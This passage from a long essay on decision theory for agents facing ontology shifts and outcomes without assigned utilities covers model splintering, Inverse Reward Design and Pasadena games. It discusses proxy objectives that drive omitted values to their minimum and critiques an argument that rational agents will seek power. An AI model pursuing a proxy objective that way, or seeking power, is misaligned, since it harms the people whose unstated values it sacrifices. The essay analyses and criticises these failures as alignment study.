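In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) traces the problem to the idea that utility is fundamentally a function of complete physical descriptions of the universe. He calls this view reductive utility. Under it, an agent that cares about beauty in a universe made of quarks needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. If physics turns out to be different, the function needs a new way to detect beauty.

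Demski prefers an approach that comes from Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which utility attaches directly to propositions. "The room is warm" can have a utility even if the agent has no idea what a warm room is ultimately made of. The agent doesn't have to value complete worlds, and there need not be any, because it may always be possible to add more detail to a proposition. The utilities only have to fit together. If X and Y are propositions that can't both be true, then

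U(X or Y) = (P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y)).

Suppose the agent gives "the room is warm" a utility of 10, and then learns from quantum physics that there are two equally likely ways for this to be true, X and Y. It can keep the 10, but the formula then requires the utilities of X and Y to average 10, so they could be 10 and 10, or 15 and 5. Unlike de Blanc's map, this allows the agent to find that a new possibility is better than any it knew before. But the formula doesn't determine which pair of utilities to choose, and it helps only if the agent can work out that X and Y are ways for the room to be warm, even if its new theory doesn't include rooms.

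A review published with the post contains a similar criticism. The reviewer agrees that the ontology problem is real but thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their utilities, and prove that the resulting agent behaves sensibly.

Demski also argues that valuing complete worlds rules out some reasonable preferences. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 for pressing a button on any day, and −10 if it never presses it. A program that calculates the utility of a complete history can search day by day for the press, but if there is no press the search never ends, so the program can't compute that history's utility of −10. An agent that values propositions needs only a probability that it will eventually press the button. Suppose it starts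 with a probability of 1/2 that it never will, 1/4 that it will on the first day, 1/8 on the second and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two. These values are easy to calculate, and they give the agent a good reason to press the button at once.

The reviewer replies that these probabilities can be impossible to compute too. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. The probability that the button is ever pressed is then the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can compute. Demski would ultimately relax the framework further and require only that nobody could too easily exploit the agent's expectations by betting against it. He acknowledges that, if delay has some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing a button forever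 while always believing that it will eventually press it.

The reviewer favours a different theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps utility functions but changes what they apply to. In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, each hypothesis covers both computations and physical states, and different hypotheses can describe physical states in quite different terms. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the physical universe is running under each hypothesis. If the agent's utility depends on which computations are running, the agent can switch from a model of atoms to one of quantum fields without rewriting its utility function, because computations are not made of either.

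The agent can therefore only have goals that we can state in terms of computations. The original theory also had a monotonicity requirement, which meant, roughly, that the agent could never judge that an additional computation made things worse. If a mind is a computation, such an agent could not prefer that a life of pure suffering not exist. The discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the requirement with new definitions. The agent must still accept the theory's metaphysics, in which something exists if the right computation is running anywhere in the universe, in any way. A goal such as making real diamonds rather than simulated ones does not obviously fit this metaphysics.

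### Concepts that splinter

A term from the old model can also have more than one possible meaning in the new one. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same place in the four-cell corridor but different places in the five-cell corridor. A utility function that assigned 1 to the old fourth cell doesn't specify which of the two the agent was supposed to want. De Blanc's method maps the old fourth cell to the right end because their sensor readings match.

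The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering. He considers a richer model that has one or more counterparts for every situation the old model could describe. Any utility function on the richer model that gives those counterparts their old values is a legitimate successor to the original. If all the reasonable successors assign the same values to the new situations, the agent can use any of them. If they assign different values, its goal has splintered. Suppose the conservationist learns that "prickly pear" covers both the invasive cactus and a harmless garden plant that never grew where she worked. "Remove the invader" and "remove everything called prickly pear" would have required the same removals in all her previous work, but only the second requires her to remove the garden plant.

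This approach can reveal that the old utility function leaves a question open, which a translation that fills in every value automatically cannot do. The agent could then ask someone or take extra care. But it needs a way to decide which successors are reasonable. If the conservationist has never been to the gate, "Remove every prickly pear except the one by the gate" also agrees with all of her previous work. If successors like that count, every goal is always ambiguous, but if only very simple ones count, the agent may overlook a real ambiguity. To draw the line, the agent must already have a way to judge which descriptions are natural.

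Armstrong calls the task of choosing between the successors "concept extrapolation". In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he places it at the very centre of making AI safe. A more capable system is largely one with a better model of the world, so its power to change things can grow while its goals remain tied to the old model. He concedes that after an extreme change of ontology, it may not be clear what to do.

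Sometimes no fact about the new model could make clear how a term in the utility function applies to it. Arbital asks whether the diamond-maker should count atoms of carbon-14, which bond just as ordinary carbon does but have two extra neutrons. The agent's definition predates its knowledge of neutrons, so either answer is consistent with that definition. Arbital compares this with asking how much to care about chimpanzees. We are used to valuing whole human minds, and once we learn that minds have parts, we have to decide how to value a creature with only some of those parts. We could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to make that decision.

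An agent in this position could ask its programmers for help, but its definition of "programmer" may no longer fit its model either. If it expects programmers to be made of classical atoms and finds only quantum fields, it has to work out how its old concepts correspond to the new model, which is the problem it needed help with, before it can ask them.

### Going back to what made the goal matter

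An agent that pursues a goal for the sake of something else can also use that purpose to decide how the goal applies to new cases. When aeroplanes appeared, people had to decide whether owning land included the right to keep aircraft out of the sky above it. Examining the old concept of ownership more closely could not settle this, because it had developed before aircraft existed, but they could ask what ownership was for. A plane passing high overhead does the owner no harm, and requiring permission from every owner along a route would make flying impractical. These reasons support a new boundary for the concept without depending on a translation of the old one.

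The temperature-controlling agent could do the same if it wanted a warm room so that the people in it would be comfortable. It could set aside its definition of temperature and look in its new model for whatever keeps people comfortable. But it would then need to find people and comfort in the new model, and if their definitions also mention atoms, it would face the same problem again. The agent needs at least one value that still applies after the model changes. A human physicist can rely on sensations for this. After learning that location is not a fundamental property, she still doesn't step out of a sixth-floor window, because she expects the fall to hurt as much as before. However, an agent that relied only on its sensations would again have a utility function over percepts and face the delusion box problem.

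To go back to the reasons for its goals, an agent must also have some. De Blanc's agent has the goal of standing at the right end of the corridor, but its utility function doesn't record why anyone gave it that goal. People have the opposite difficulty, because they often come to value for its own sake something they first valued as a means. A child who learned to share her toys because adults praised her may come to care about generosity whether or not anyone notices. If she rebuilt her values from the original rewards, she would go back to valuing praise and stop valuing generosity for its own sake.

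Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends a more conservative starting point, modelled on a rule in science. A new theory of astronomy still has to explain why the sun appears to rise and set, and a new account of what people are made of should by default leave us caring about people. Under this rule, the physicist goes on keeping rooms warm and staying away from high windows. The rule helps less when the diamond-maker has a lump of carbon-14, because there is no earlier judgement to preserve.

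## Choosing when an outcome has been given no utility

The diamond-maker knows exactly what a lump of carbon-14 is, and a conservationist who has started to worry about moth plagues knows roughly what such a plague would look like. Both still have to act, even though their utility functions don't cover these things.

Suppose the conservationist adds a third state to her table, "the moth becomes a pest", and gives it a probability of 0.1. The other two states get 0.45 each. If x is the missing utility, releasing the moth scores

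0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × (−2) + 0.1 × x = 3.6 + 0.1x,

and uprooting by hand still scores 0. She might not even be able to name the third state. If her new column just says "something else", and that is definite enough to have a probability, the arithmetic is the same, but she has less to go on when she thinks about x.

### Entering a default

The simplest response is to give the outcome a default utility. On the scale of the conservationist's table, a default of 0 gives releasing the moth a score of 3.6, so she releases it. A default of −100 gives −6.4, so she doesn't. URMAX, the exploring algorithm, would use the highest possible reward, which is 10 here, and the score would be 4.6. But the conservationist can't take the moths back after releasing them.

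A designer can also set a default unintentionally by leaving something out of an agent's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and whose utility rises with each. She acts through a robot and gives it an objective that includes only some of these attributes. Changes in the others don't affect the robot's score, as if each always had a fixed default value. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

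If the robot's efforts bring the world to a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, and improve its score. This alone doesn't mean the person is worse off, since the exchange might be worth it to her.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Her utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's objective depends only on revenue and engagement. Suppose it starts from a ranking with a lot of diversity and well-being, and that it treats revenue and engagement alike and does the same with diversity and well-being.

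| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Robot's score | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer gains at first because revenue and engagement start low, and a small increase in them outweighs the resulting losses. After the midpoint, the robot's score keeps rising while her utility falls.

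The main theorem gives two conditions under which such a loss has no limit. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for any level of utility, the possible states that give the person at least that much must form a compact set. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both hold, a robot that keeps improving its score will eventually push the person's utility below any level we name, whichever attributes the objective mentions and whatever method the robot uses.

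The recommender is not strictly a case of this theorem, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as one. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources, but in the recommender, resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so lowering an attribute below zero uses more resources. The robot therefore has no reason to push diversity below zero, and the designer's utility stops falling at 14.1.

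A case that does meet the conditions has two attributes, *c* for control of the cactus and *n* for the health of the native plants, with *c* + *n* never above zero. Let the conservationist's utility be −e^(−c) − e^(−n), so that each further gain in an attribute matters less and each further loss matters more. An agent that counts only *c* takes her through these stages:

| *c* | *n* | Her utility |
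|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

If her utility were *c* + *n*, every unit taken from the native plants would bring an equally valuable unit of cactus control, and the agent could continue forever without making her worse off. Real native plants also can't decline past extinction, so her loss would be limited, though it could still be terrible.

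The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which summarises the referees' opinions, is favourable on balance. It also includes doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and a complaint that the conditions are not very transparent. The recommender example gives some support to that complaint.

One remedy is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in its score is a real gain for the person. The conservationist could do the same by considering only pest controls that leave the native plants as they are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is difficult to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

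The other remedy is for the person to keep revising the objective. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another before she can react. She can then guarantee no better result than she would get by switching it off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources, however, she can do better by having it optimise the attributes that currently bring her the most utility per unit of resources. At the start of the recommender example these are revenue and engagement. At the midpoint all four attributes bring her equal utility per unit, and she should stop the robot there. This improvement is guaranteed only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks it.

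### How precise the number has to be

The conservationist often doesn't need a default, because a bound on x may be enough. With the new probabilities, she should release the moth if x is above −36, so she only has to decide whether it is.

She can ask herself whether she would accept a gamble with a 22% chance of a moth plague and a 78% chance of getting rid of the cactus, or would rather leave the cactus thriving. At a utility of −36 the two options are almost exactly equal, so if she would clearly accept the gamble, she should release the moth.

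The threshold depends on how likely the plague is. If its probability is *p* and the other two states are equally likely, releasing the moth maximises expected utility when x is above −4(1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Probability of a plague | Release the moth if x is above |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −396 |
| 0.05 | −76 |
| 0.1 | −36 |
| 0.2 | −16 |
| 0.5 | −4 |

If she thinks the probability of a plague is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.2 and is sure that a plague would be no worse than −16, she can release the moth without settling on an exact probability or utility. She can likewise decide against releasing it if she is sure that a plague would be worse than −76. She needs to think harder only if the plague's utility might fall between those values.

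The calculation treats uprooting by hand as worth 0 even in the third state. If the third state is "something else", uprooting might have unforeseen results too, and −36 is then the threshold for the difference between the two unknown outcomes. That difference can be easier to judge than either outcome alone. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, someone choosing a pension can ignore the chance of a meteorite killing everyone because it would affect every investment in the same way.

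### Giving the unknown a price

In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø extended their theory of growing awareness to agents who expect to discover outcomes they can't yet describe. They use an agent's preferences to determine how likely she thinks such a discovery is and what utility she gives to the unknown outcome, which may not exist. Her expected utility then has one extra term, the probability of the unknown outcome multiplied by its utility. That utility reflects her attitude to the unknown, such as fear or excitement.

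The theory assigns a utility to an outcome the agent can't describe, but bases it on her general attitude to the unknown. Someone who enjoys surprises when she travels may not want to be surprised by an insect. Schipper notes that Vierø has since developed a version that allows for different unknowns.

Steele and Stefánsson object to treating the utility of the unknown as only a taste for surprises. They think an agent can base it on the same kinds of considerations as any other utility. A policy-maker considering spraying particles into the stratosphere may give the unforeseen effects a negative utility because the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies disrupted natural and social systems. The conservationist has only the record of the three earlier insects. If she rates the two cases of damage to native plants at −10 and the one case of disease at −30, the average is about −17, well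 above the threshold of −36. But she can't learn much from three cases about a rare disaster, which is what would take x below the threshold.

Steele and Stefánsson also show how to infer the utility of an unnamed possibility from choices. Suppose the policy-maker would prefer to spray the particles if she knew that one of the possibilities she can name would come true, but all things considered she prefers not to. Her utility for the unnamed possibility must then be low enough to outweigh the rest. On this account, she can be cautious about the unknown and still maximise expected utility.

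The conservationist's refusal to release the moth would likewise show that she rates "something else" below −36, if we know that she gives it a probability of 0.1. If we don't know the probability, her refusal is just as consistent with a probability of 0.2 and a utility of −20. The method doesn't work if she suspects that *every* outcome in her table could turn out better or worse because of some property she hasn't thought of, since she would then have no fully described outcomes to compare with the unknown one.

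### Deferring to a more aware self

The conservationist might not know what a plague would be worth to her, but she might have some idea of what she will think once she understands plagues better. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle, Awareness Reflection, that connects these expectations with her present beliefs. If an agent will become more aware and nothing else will happen to her, her present probability for a proposition should equal the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

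The informal argument is that she has no reason to distrust someone who is exactly like her but aware of more. If she expects to become less confident that the moth will eat the cactus, she should be less confident already. The formal argument is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee that she loses money.

Suppose that the conservationist thinks there is a 0.5 chance that, after becoming more aware, she will give "the moth eats the cactus" a probability of 0.4. But if she supposes now that this will happen, she still gives it 0.6. A bookmaker sells her three bets:

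| Bet | Price | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 1 if her later probability is 0.4 *and* the moth eats the cactus |
| 2 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.6 if her later probability is *not* 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.2 if her later probability is 0.4 |

Every price is fair by her own probabilities. She pays 0.70 in total. If her later probability isn't 0.4, she wins 0.6 from the second bet and nothing from the others, so she loses 0.10. If it is 0.4, she wins 0.2 from the third bet. The bookmaker then offers her 0.4 for a promise to pay him 1 if the moth eats the cactus, which she now thinks is a fair price. If the moth does eat it, the 1 she owes cancels the 1 she wins from the first bet. So she receives 0.6 in all, whatever the moth does, and again loses 0.10.

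Awareness Reflection is less restrictive than reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone deciding whether to go to the beach. She gives sunshine and cloud a probability of 0.4 each and leaves 0.2 for some kind of weather she hasn't thought of. She expects that when she thinks of it, her probabilities for sunshine and cloud will become either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal probability. The expected value of each is 0.4, the same as now, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection even though she is certain that the ratio between them will change.

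A companion principle for preferences says that an agent should not prefer one option now while predicting that she would prefer the other if she were simply more aware. "Predicting" here means averaging the expected utilities she might later assign. Suppose the conservationist thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she will come to rate a plague at −5 and a 0.2 chance that she will rate it at −100, and expects nothing else in her table to change. The average is −24, so releasing the moth scores 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2, and if she has to choose today, she should release it.

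The argument for this principle, which isn't a traditional Dutch book, concerns someone who prefers the beach now but predicts that she will prefer to stay at home once she is more aware. She should be willing to pay to remove the option of staying at home, which means paying to act on less information. Steele and Stefánsson contrast her with a father of toddlers who has a vasectomy so that he can't give in to a later wish for another child. He is also restricting his future self, but he remembers the sleepless nights better now than he will then.

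Both principles require the agent to predict her future attitudes. If the conservationist had expected, with probability 0.9, to rate the plague at −100, then by the same principle she should have kept uprooting. The principle doesn't determine which prediction she should make. The Dutch book also requires her to have a probability for each of her possible later beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson allow that Awareness Reflection may simply describe how a rational agent arrives at her present probabilities.

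### Outcomes that have to be lived through

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that an agent may be able to name an outcome but not to value it in advance. In her best-known example, someone deciding whether to have a first child can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she is one. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if we can't know what it is like without having it, and *personally* transformative if it changes our fundamental values. Steele and Stefánsson report Paul's view that someone choosing such an experience can at most consider the value of discovering what it is like.

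They reply, as Bykvist and Stefánsson did in 2017, that we can evaluate an option without fully knowing what it will be like. People choose between going to a film festival and staying at home, even though part of a festival's appeal is the chance of finding a genre they have never heard of. The threshold calculation supports this reply. A person who can't imagine a new genre may still be sure that an evening of it will be no worse than a dull dinner, and that can be enough to decide.

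The reply is less convincing when the outcome could be very good or very bad. A prospective parent might think that having a child could be the best thing in her life or the worst, and neither bound would tell her whether to have one. Other people's reports could narrow the range, if she has reason to think her experience will resemble theirs.

Personal transformation causes a different problem. Suppose that a woman rates being a parent at −5 and knows that she will come to rate it at 20 if she has a child. She then has two utilities for the same outcome and no rule for choosing between them. She can't appeal to the companion principle to Awareness Reflection, because it applies only when she becomes more aware and nothing else about her changes, whereas here her values change too. Steele and Stefánsson set such cases aside.

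### Treating the utility as uncertain

An agent that averages over possible utilities can still take a large risk. A moth plague with a 0.8 chance of having utility −5 and a 0.2 chance of having utility −100 averaged −24, and at that value releasing the moth was still the better option. The agent could instead keep all the candidate utilities and choose an option that does well under every one of them. If the plague's utility is −100, releasing the moth scores −6.4, so an agent that plans for the worst candidate keeps uprooting by hand.

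*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a robot that doesn't take its reward function literally. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes across lava. Because Alice didn't design the reward function for lava, it may give lava any value, and the robot may drive straight in.

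The robot avoids this by treating Alice's reward function as *evidence* of what she wants. It assumes that she is likely to have chosen a function to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by her real standards, in the environment she had in mind. In symbols,

P(written reward given true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and V is the true reward that a robot following the written function would be expected to earn in that environment. The number β measures how good the robot thinks Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to a probability distribution over true ones.

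The robot learns quite a lot about grass from Alice's choice, but it remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. The environment she had in mind contained no lava, so a reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have led to exactly the same behaviour there.

This uncertainty has no effect if the robot maximises average reward. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step on dirt is worth −1. The long route takes seven steps on dirt. The short route takes three and also crosses lava, which is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or 20.

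| Route | If lava is −20 | If lava is 0 | If lava is 20 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across lava | −13 | 7 | 27 | 7 | −13 |
| Long, on dirt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that maximised its average reward over the possible reward functions would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible reward functions and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample, so it takes the long way round.

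Planning for the worst case again lets the arbitrary zero point affect the robot's choice. Suppose one candidate reward function gives action A a reward of 5 and action B a reward of 1, while another gives A 3 and B 4. A's worst reward is 3 and B's is 1, so the robot chooses A. If each function's zero point is shifted so that B is worth 0, A is worth 4 under the first and −1 under the second. The robot then chooses B, although the difference in reward between A and B is unchanged under each function.

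The robot therefore needs a fixed reference point. It could give its starting position the same value on every candidate function, so that it tends to stay put when it is very unsure. Or it could compare its rewards with those of typical behaviour in the training environment. The second method worked best in a preliminary comparison, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because their training and test environments were similar, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

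"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the easier versions, the robot's sensors could identify each type of terrain, and it reliably avoided lava that a robot following the written reward literally might cross. In one of these versions, two sets of sensors had always agreed in training, but in testing one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The robot went to the target on which both agreed.

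In the harder versions, none of the robot's sensor readings directly indicated lava. Each square produced 50 numbers, with a different pattern for each type of terrain, and the written reward came from examples of dirt, grass and the target. When the reward depended directly on the 50 numbers, the robot still avoided lava. When a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, because the program could label lava as the target.

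The experiment shows, in a small world with simple rewards, how an agent can be cautious about something its designer forgot. The robot considers only reward functions that are weighted sums of the features it observes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if those features were the colours of the terrain, probably no weighted sum would come close to what Alice wants. The robot must also know which environment she designed the reward for.

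Later work has kept the same basic inference. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot also asks its designer questions to learn more about the true reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the cautious policy as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled functions. This isn't quite the same as planning for the worst case, since an option that earns the same mediocre reward under every function has no variance, even if another option beats it on every function.

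Asking the designer questions matters because caution alone can't distinguish bad novelties from good ones. If the lava in the table were replaced with a heap of gold that Alice would love, the robot would still avoid it, since its candidate values would be the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a limitation and expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to overcoming it.

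Judging options by their worst case also requires a limit on how bad that case can be. If the conservationist put no lower limit on how bad a moth plague might be, she would refuse to release the moth however small the probability of a plague. If uprooting by hand could also have unknown consequences, she would have no acceptable option. She can avoid this by setting a lower bound on x, the plague's utility, but a bound above −36 would have settled the choice at the start.

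### Keeping options open

The conservationist might be able to find out what a plague would be worth to her before she decides, for example by visiting a region that has had one. Releasing the moth today rules this out, but uprooting for another season doesn't. With the same probabilities as before, there is a 0.8 chance that she will come back rating a plague at −5 and release the moth, which would then score 3.1. There is a 0.2 chance that she will rate it at −100 and carry on uprooting, which scores 0. Waiting is therefore worth

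0.8 × 3.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.48,

compared with 1.2 for releasing the moth today. She should wait unless the visit and the delay would together cost her more than 1.28.

The economist David Kreps developed a general theory of this preference for flexibility in 1979. His agent chooses a menu now and an item from it later. A diner who knows today that she will want fish doesn't care whether the restaurant also serves chicken. If she prefers a menu with both to a menu with either dish alone, she must think she might want either.

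Kreps imposes two main conditions on preferences between menus. A larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it includes. And if adding some dishes to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after we have added other dishes to both versions. He proves that an agent who ranks every menu and satisfies these conditions acts as if she were uncertain about her future tastes, and valued a menu M at

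V(M) = the sum, over all possible future tastes *s*, of the highest utility that any dish in M has under *s*.

The theory derives her possible tastes from her preferences, so we don't need to know in advance what she is unsure about. It works well for outcomes she can describe but not value, but less well for outcomes she hasn't thought of, because she has to know what is on each menu. The test that detects unawareness by checking whether an agent would pay to put off a decision extends this idea.

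Kreps's first condition is not always reasonable. A larger menu can be worse for someone on a diet, and keeping an option open can have its own drawbacks.

### An agent that knows of no goal

An argument from online debates about AI takes the case for flexibility to an extreme by applying it to an agent that knows of no utilities of its own. Its proponents say the agent might still have a goal it hasn't discovered, just as aliens might exist even though we haven't found any. It might also acquire a goal later. They argue that the agent should therefore prepare for any goal, and since resources and influence are useful for almost everything, it should seek power. They conclude that every sufficiently rational agent will end up seeking power. This would contradict the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent can combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final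 goal.

The argument is right that an outcome with no assigned utility differs from one with a utility of zero. But the step from "I may have a goal" to "I should prepare for it" assumes that the agent wants its possible goals to succeed, when it might be indifferent to them or want them to fail. Critics have pointed out that "prepare for any goal" is itself a goal, and that ignorance about what the agent values doesn't give it that goal. The argument's defender replies that the burden of proof falls equally on those who assume that the agent *doesn't* care about its future. That might be a fair reply to someone who claimed that no such agent would seek power, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that some agents could be indifferent.

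The argument also relies on something like Kreps's first condition, that having more options is never worse. But gathering power works against some goals, such as using as few resources as possible or doing as little harm as possible. Suppose the agent thinks its unknown goal is equally likely to give a large stock of resources a value of 10 or −10. The average is 0, so the agent has no reason to start collecting. It can conclude that power is a good bet only if it already believes that goals that favour resources are more likely or more important. The defender of the argument also appeals to the possibility of an infinitely valuable outcome, which would outweigh everything else however unlikely it was. But if there may be infinitely good outcomes, there may also be infinitely bad ones, and seeking power might lead to either.

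Uncertainty about values gives an agent a reason to keep its options open if it already cares about getting those values right. The conservationist waits because she wants to act on her considered view of moth plagues, and the robot in Lavaland avoids lava because its designers built it to pursue whatever Alice really wants. An agent with a fixed utility function that counts only eradicated cactus will keep its options open when that helps it kill more cactus, but by its own standards it gains nothing from preparing for the possibility that it should have cared about the native plants.

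## Actions whose expected utility does not exist

An agent may have a utility for every outcome and a probability for every state, and still have no finite expected utility for an option. If the option has infinitely many possible outcomes, its expected utility is a sum of infinitely many terms, which may be infinite or have no definite value. This can happen only if there is no limit on how good or bad the outcomes can be. The standard examples are coin-tossing games.

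### Two coin games

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Suppose the payoffs are in units of utility. The first outcome contributes ½ × 2 = 1 to the game's expected utility, the second contributes ¼ × 4 = 1, and each later outcome also contributes 1, so the total is infinite.

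If we allow infinite scores, an expected-utility agent prefers this game to any fixed payoff, although the chance of winning more than 16 is only one in sixteen. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, think most people would pay at most $25 to play for the same amounts in dollars. The theory has a more serious problem with a second game, which pays one unit more than the first however the coin lands. The second game is plainly better, but the theory ranks the two as equal because both have an infinite score.

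Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced a more troublesome variant, the Pasadena game, in *Vexing expectations* (2004). If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is odd and loses that amount when *n* is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
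| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

The last column begins what mathematicians call the alternating harmonic series. If we add its terms from the top down, the total approaches ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.693. But we could have listed the same outcomes in another order. Suppose we take one gain, then four losses, then the next gain, then the next four losses:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/3 − 1/10 − 1/12 − 1/14 − 1/16 + …

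Every term still appears exactly once, but the total now approaches zero. Other patterns give other totals.

| Order of the terms | Total |
|---|---|
| Two gains, then one loss | 1.040 |
| One gain, then one loss | 0.693 |
| One gain, then two losses | 0.347 |
| One gain, then four losses | 0 |
| One gain, then sixteen losses | −0.693 |

We can get any total we like by reordering the terms, because the gains (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) grow without limit and so do the losses. To reach 10, we add gains until the total passes 10, then one loss, then more gains until it passes 10 again, and so on. The terms keep shrinking, so the total settles on 10. If the terms have a finite total when we count all of them as positive, every order gives the same answer, which is why ordinary expected utilities don't depend on how we write out the table.

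An agent could easily miss the problem. If it added the terms in the order of the tosses, its total would be within 0.001 of ln 2 after about 500 terms and would look like any other expected utility. It could check by adding the terms without their minus signs, but that total grows slowly and is only about 14 after a million terms. Adding more terms could never show that the total grows without limit, so the agent would need a proof.

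One response is that the tosses happen in a definite order, so the agent should add the terms in that order. Nover and Hájek reject this. *Putting Expectations in Order* replies that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, and that its real problem with the Pasadena game is that it gives too many conflicting verdicts rather than none. But it is hard to see why the order of the tosses should matter to someone who cares only about payoffs and their probabilities. A machine could pick *n* in a single step with the same probabilities, leaving no tosses to put in order.

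Fixing the order would also leave some games without a value. The same paper introduces the Alternating St Petersburg game, whose payoffs of 2, 4, 8 and so on alternate between losses and gains. Each outcome contributes either −1 or +1 to the expected utility, so the running total switches between −1 and 0 for ever.

### A small chance is enough

The Pasadena game would be only a curiosity if an agent could avoid it by refusing to play. But an option that carries *any* chance of leading to the game has no expected utility either. Suppose that releasing the moth would lead to the Pasadena game with a probability of one in a billion, and would otherwise be worth 4, as before. Its score is then

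0.999999999 × 4 + 0.000000001 × (1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …).

Dividing the series by a billion doesn't help, because reordering its terms can still make it total any number. To get a score of −100, we need an order in which the series in brackets totals about −104 billion. If uprooting the cactus by hand carries the same tiny chance, the conservationist has no score for either option. This differs from the undefined score for an act she is certain not to take, because here all of her probabilities are well defined.

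She could avoid this by giving the game a probability of zero. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, considers whether an agent who cares about everyone's welfare can reasonably do so. It seems overconfident to rule out that anyone will ever play such a game for moral stakes, but the agent might know that no one will, perhaps because it is physically impossible. It may also be unreasonable to give zero probability to any particular *amount* of value, but it doesn't follow that every conceivable *gamble* over amounts of value must get a positive probability. Wilkinson therefore doesn't rely much on the argument that a probability of zero is overconfident.

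A second argument concerns the far future, about which we have almost no evidence. Life might spread to clusters so far apart that no disaster could reach them all, and each cluster might found new ones. Together, the clusters could then last for an enormous number of years. If we also don't know whether life in them will be good or bad on average, the future's total value could be hugely positive or hugely negative. In Wilkinson's model, the probability of extreme totals falls so slowly as the totals grow that the expected value doesn't exist.

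The model may well be wrong, since growth might have physical limits or some exotic disaster might strike every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that the model doesn't have to be likely, because any non-zero probability that something like it is true leaves every option without an expected value. This conclusion depends on counting all lives equally, wherever and whenever they occur, and adding up their value without limit. The conservationist cares only about weeds and pests on a finite amount of land, so the fate of distant galaxies doesn't affect her scores.

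### An obvious preference without a score

Nover and Hájek's second game, the Altadena game, is the Pasadena game with one unit added to every payoff. The player gets 3 instead of 2 if the first toss is heads, and loses 1 instead of 2 if the first heads comes on the second toss.

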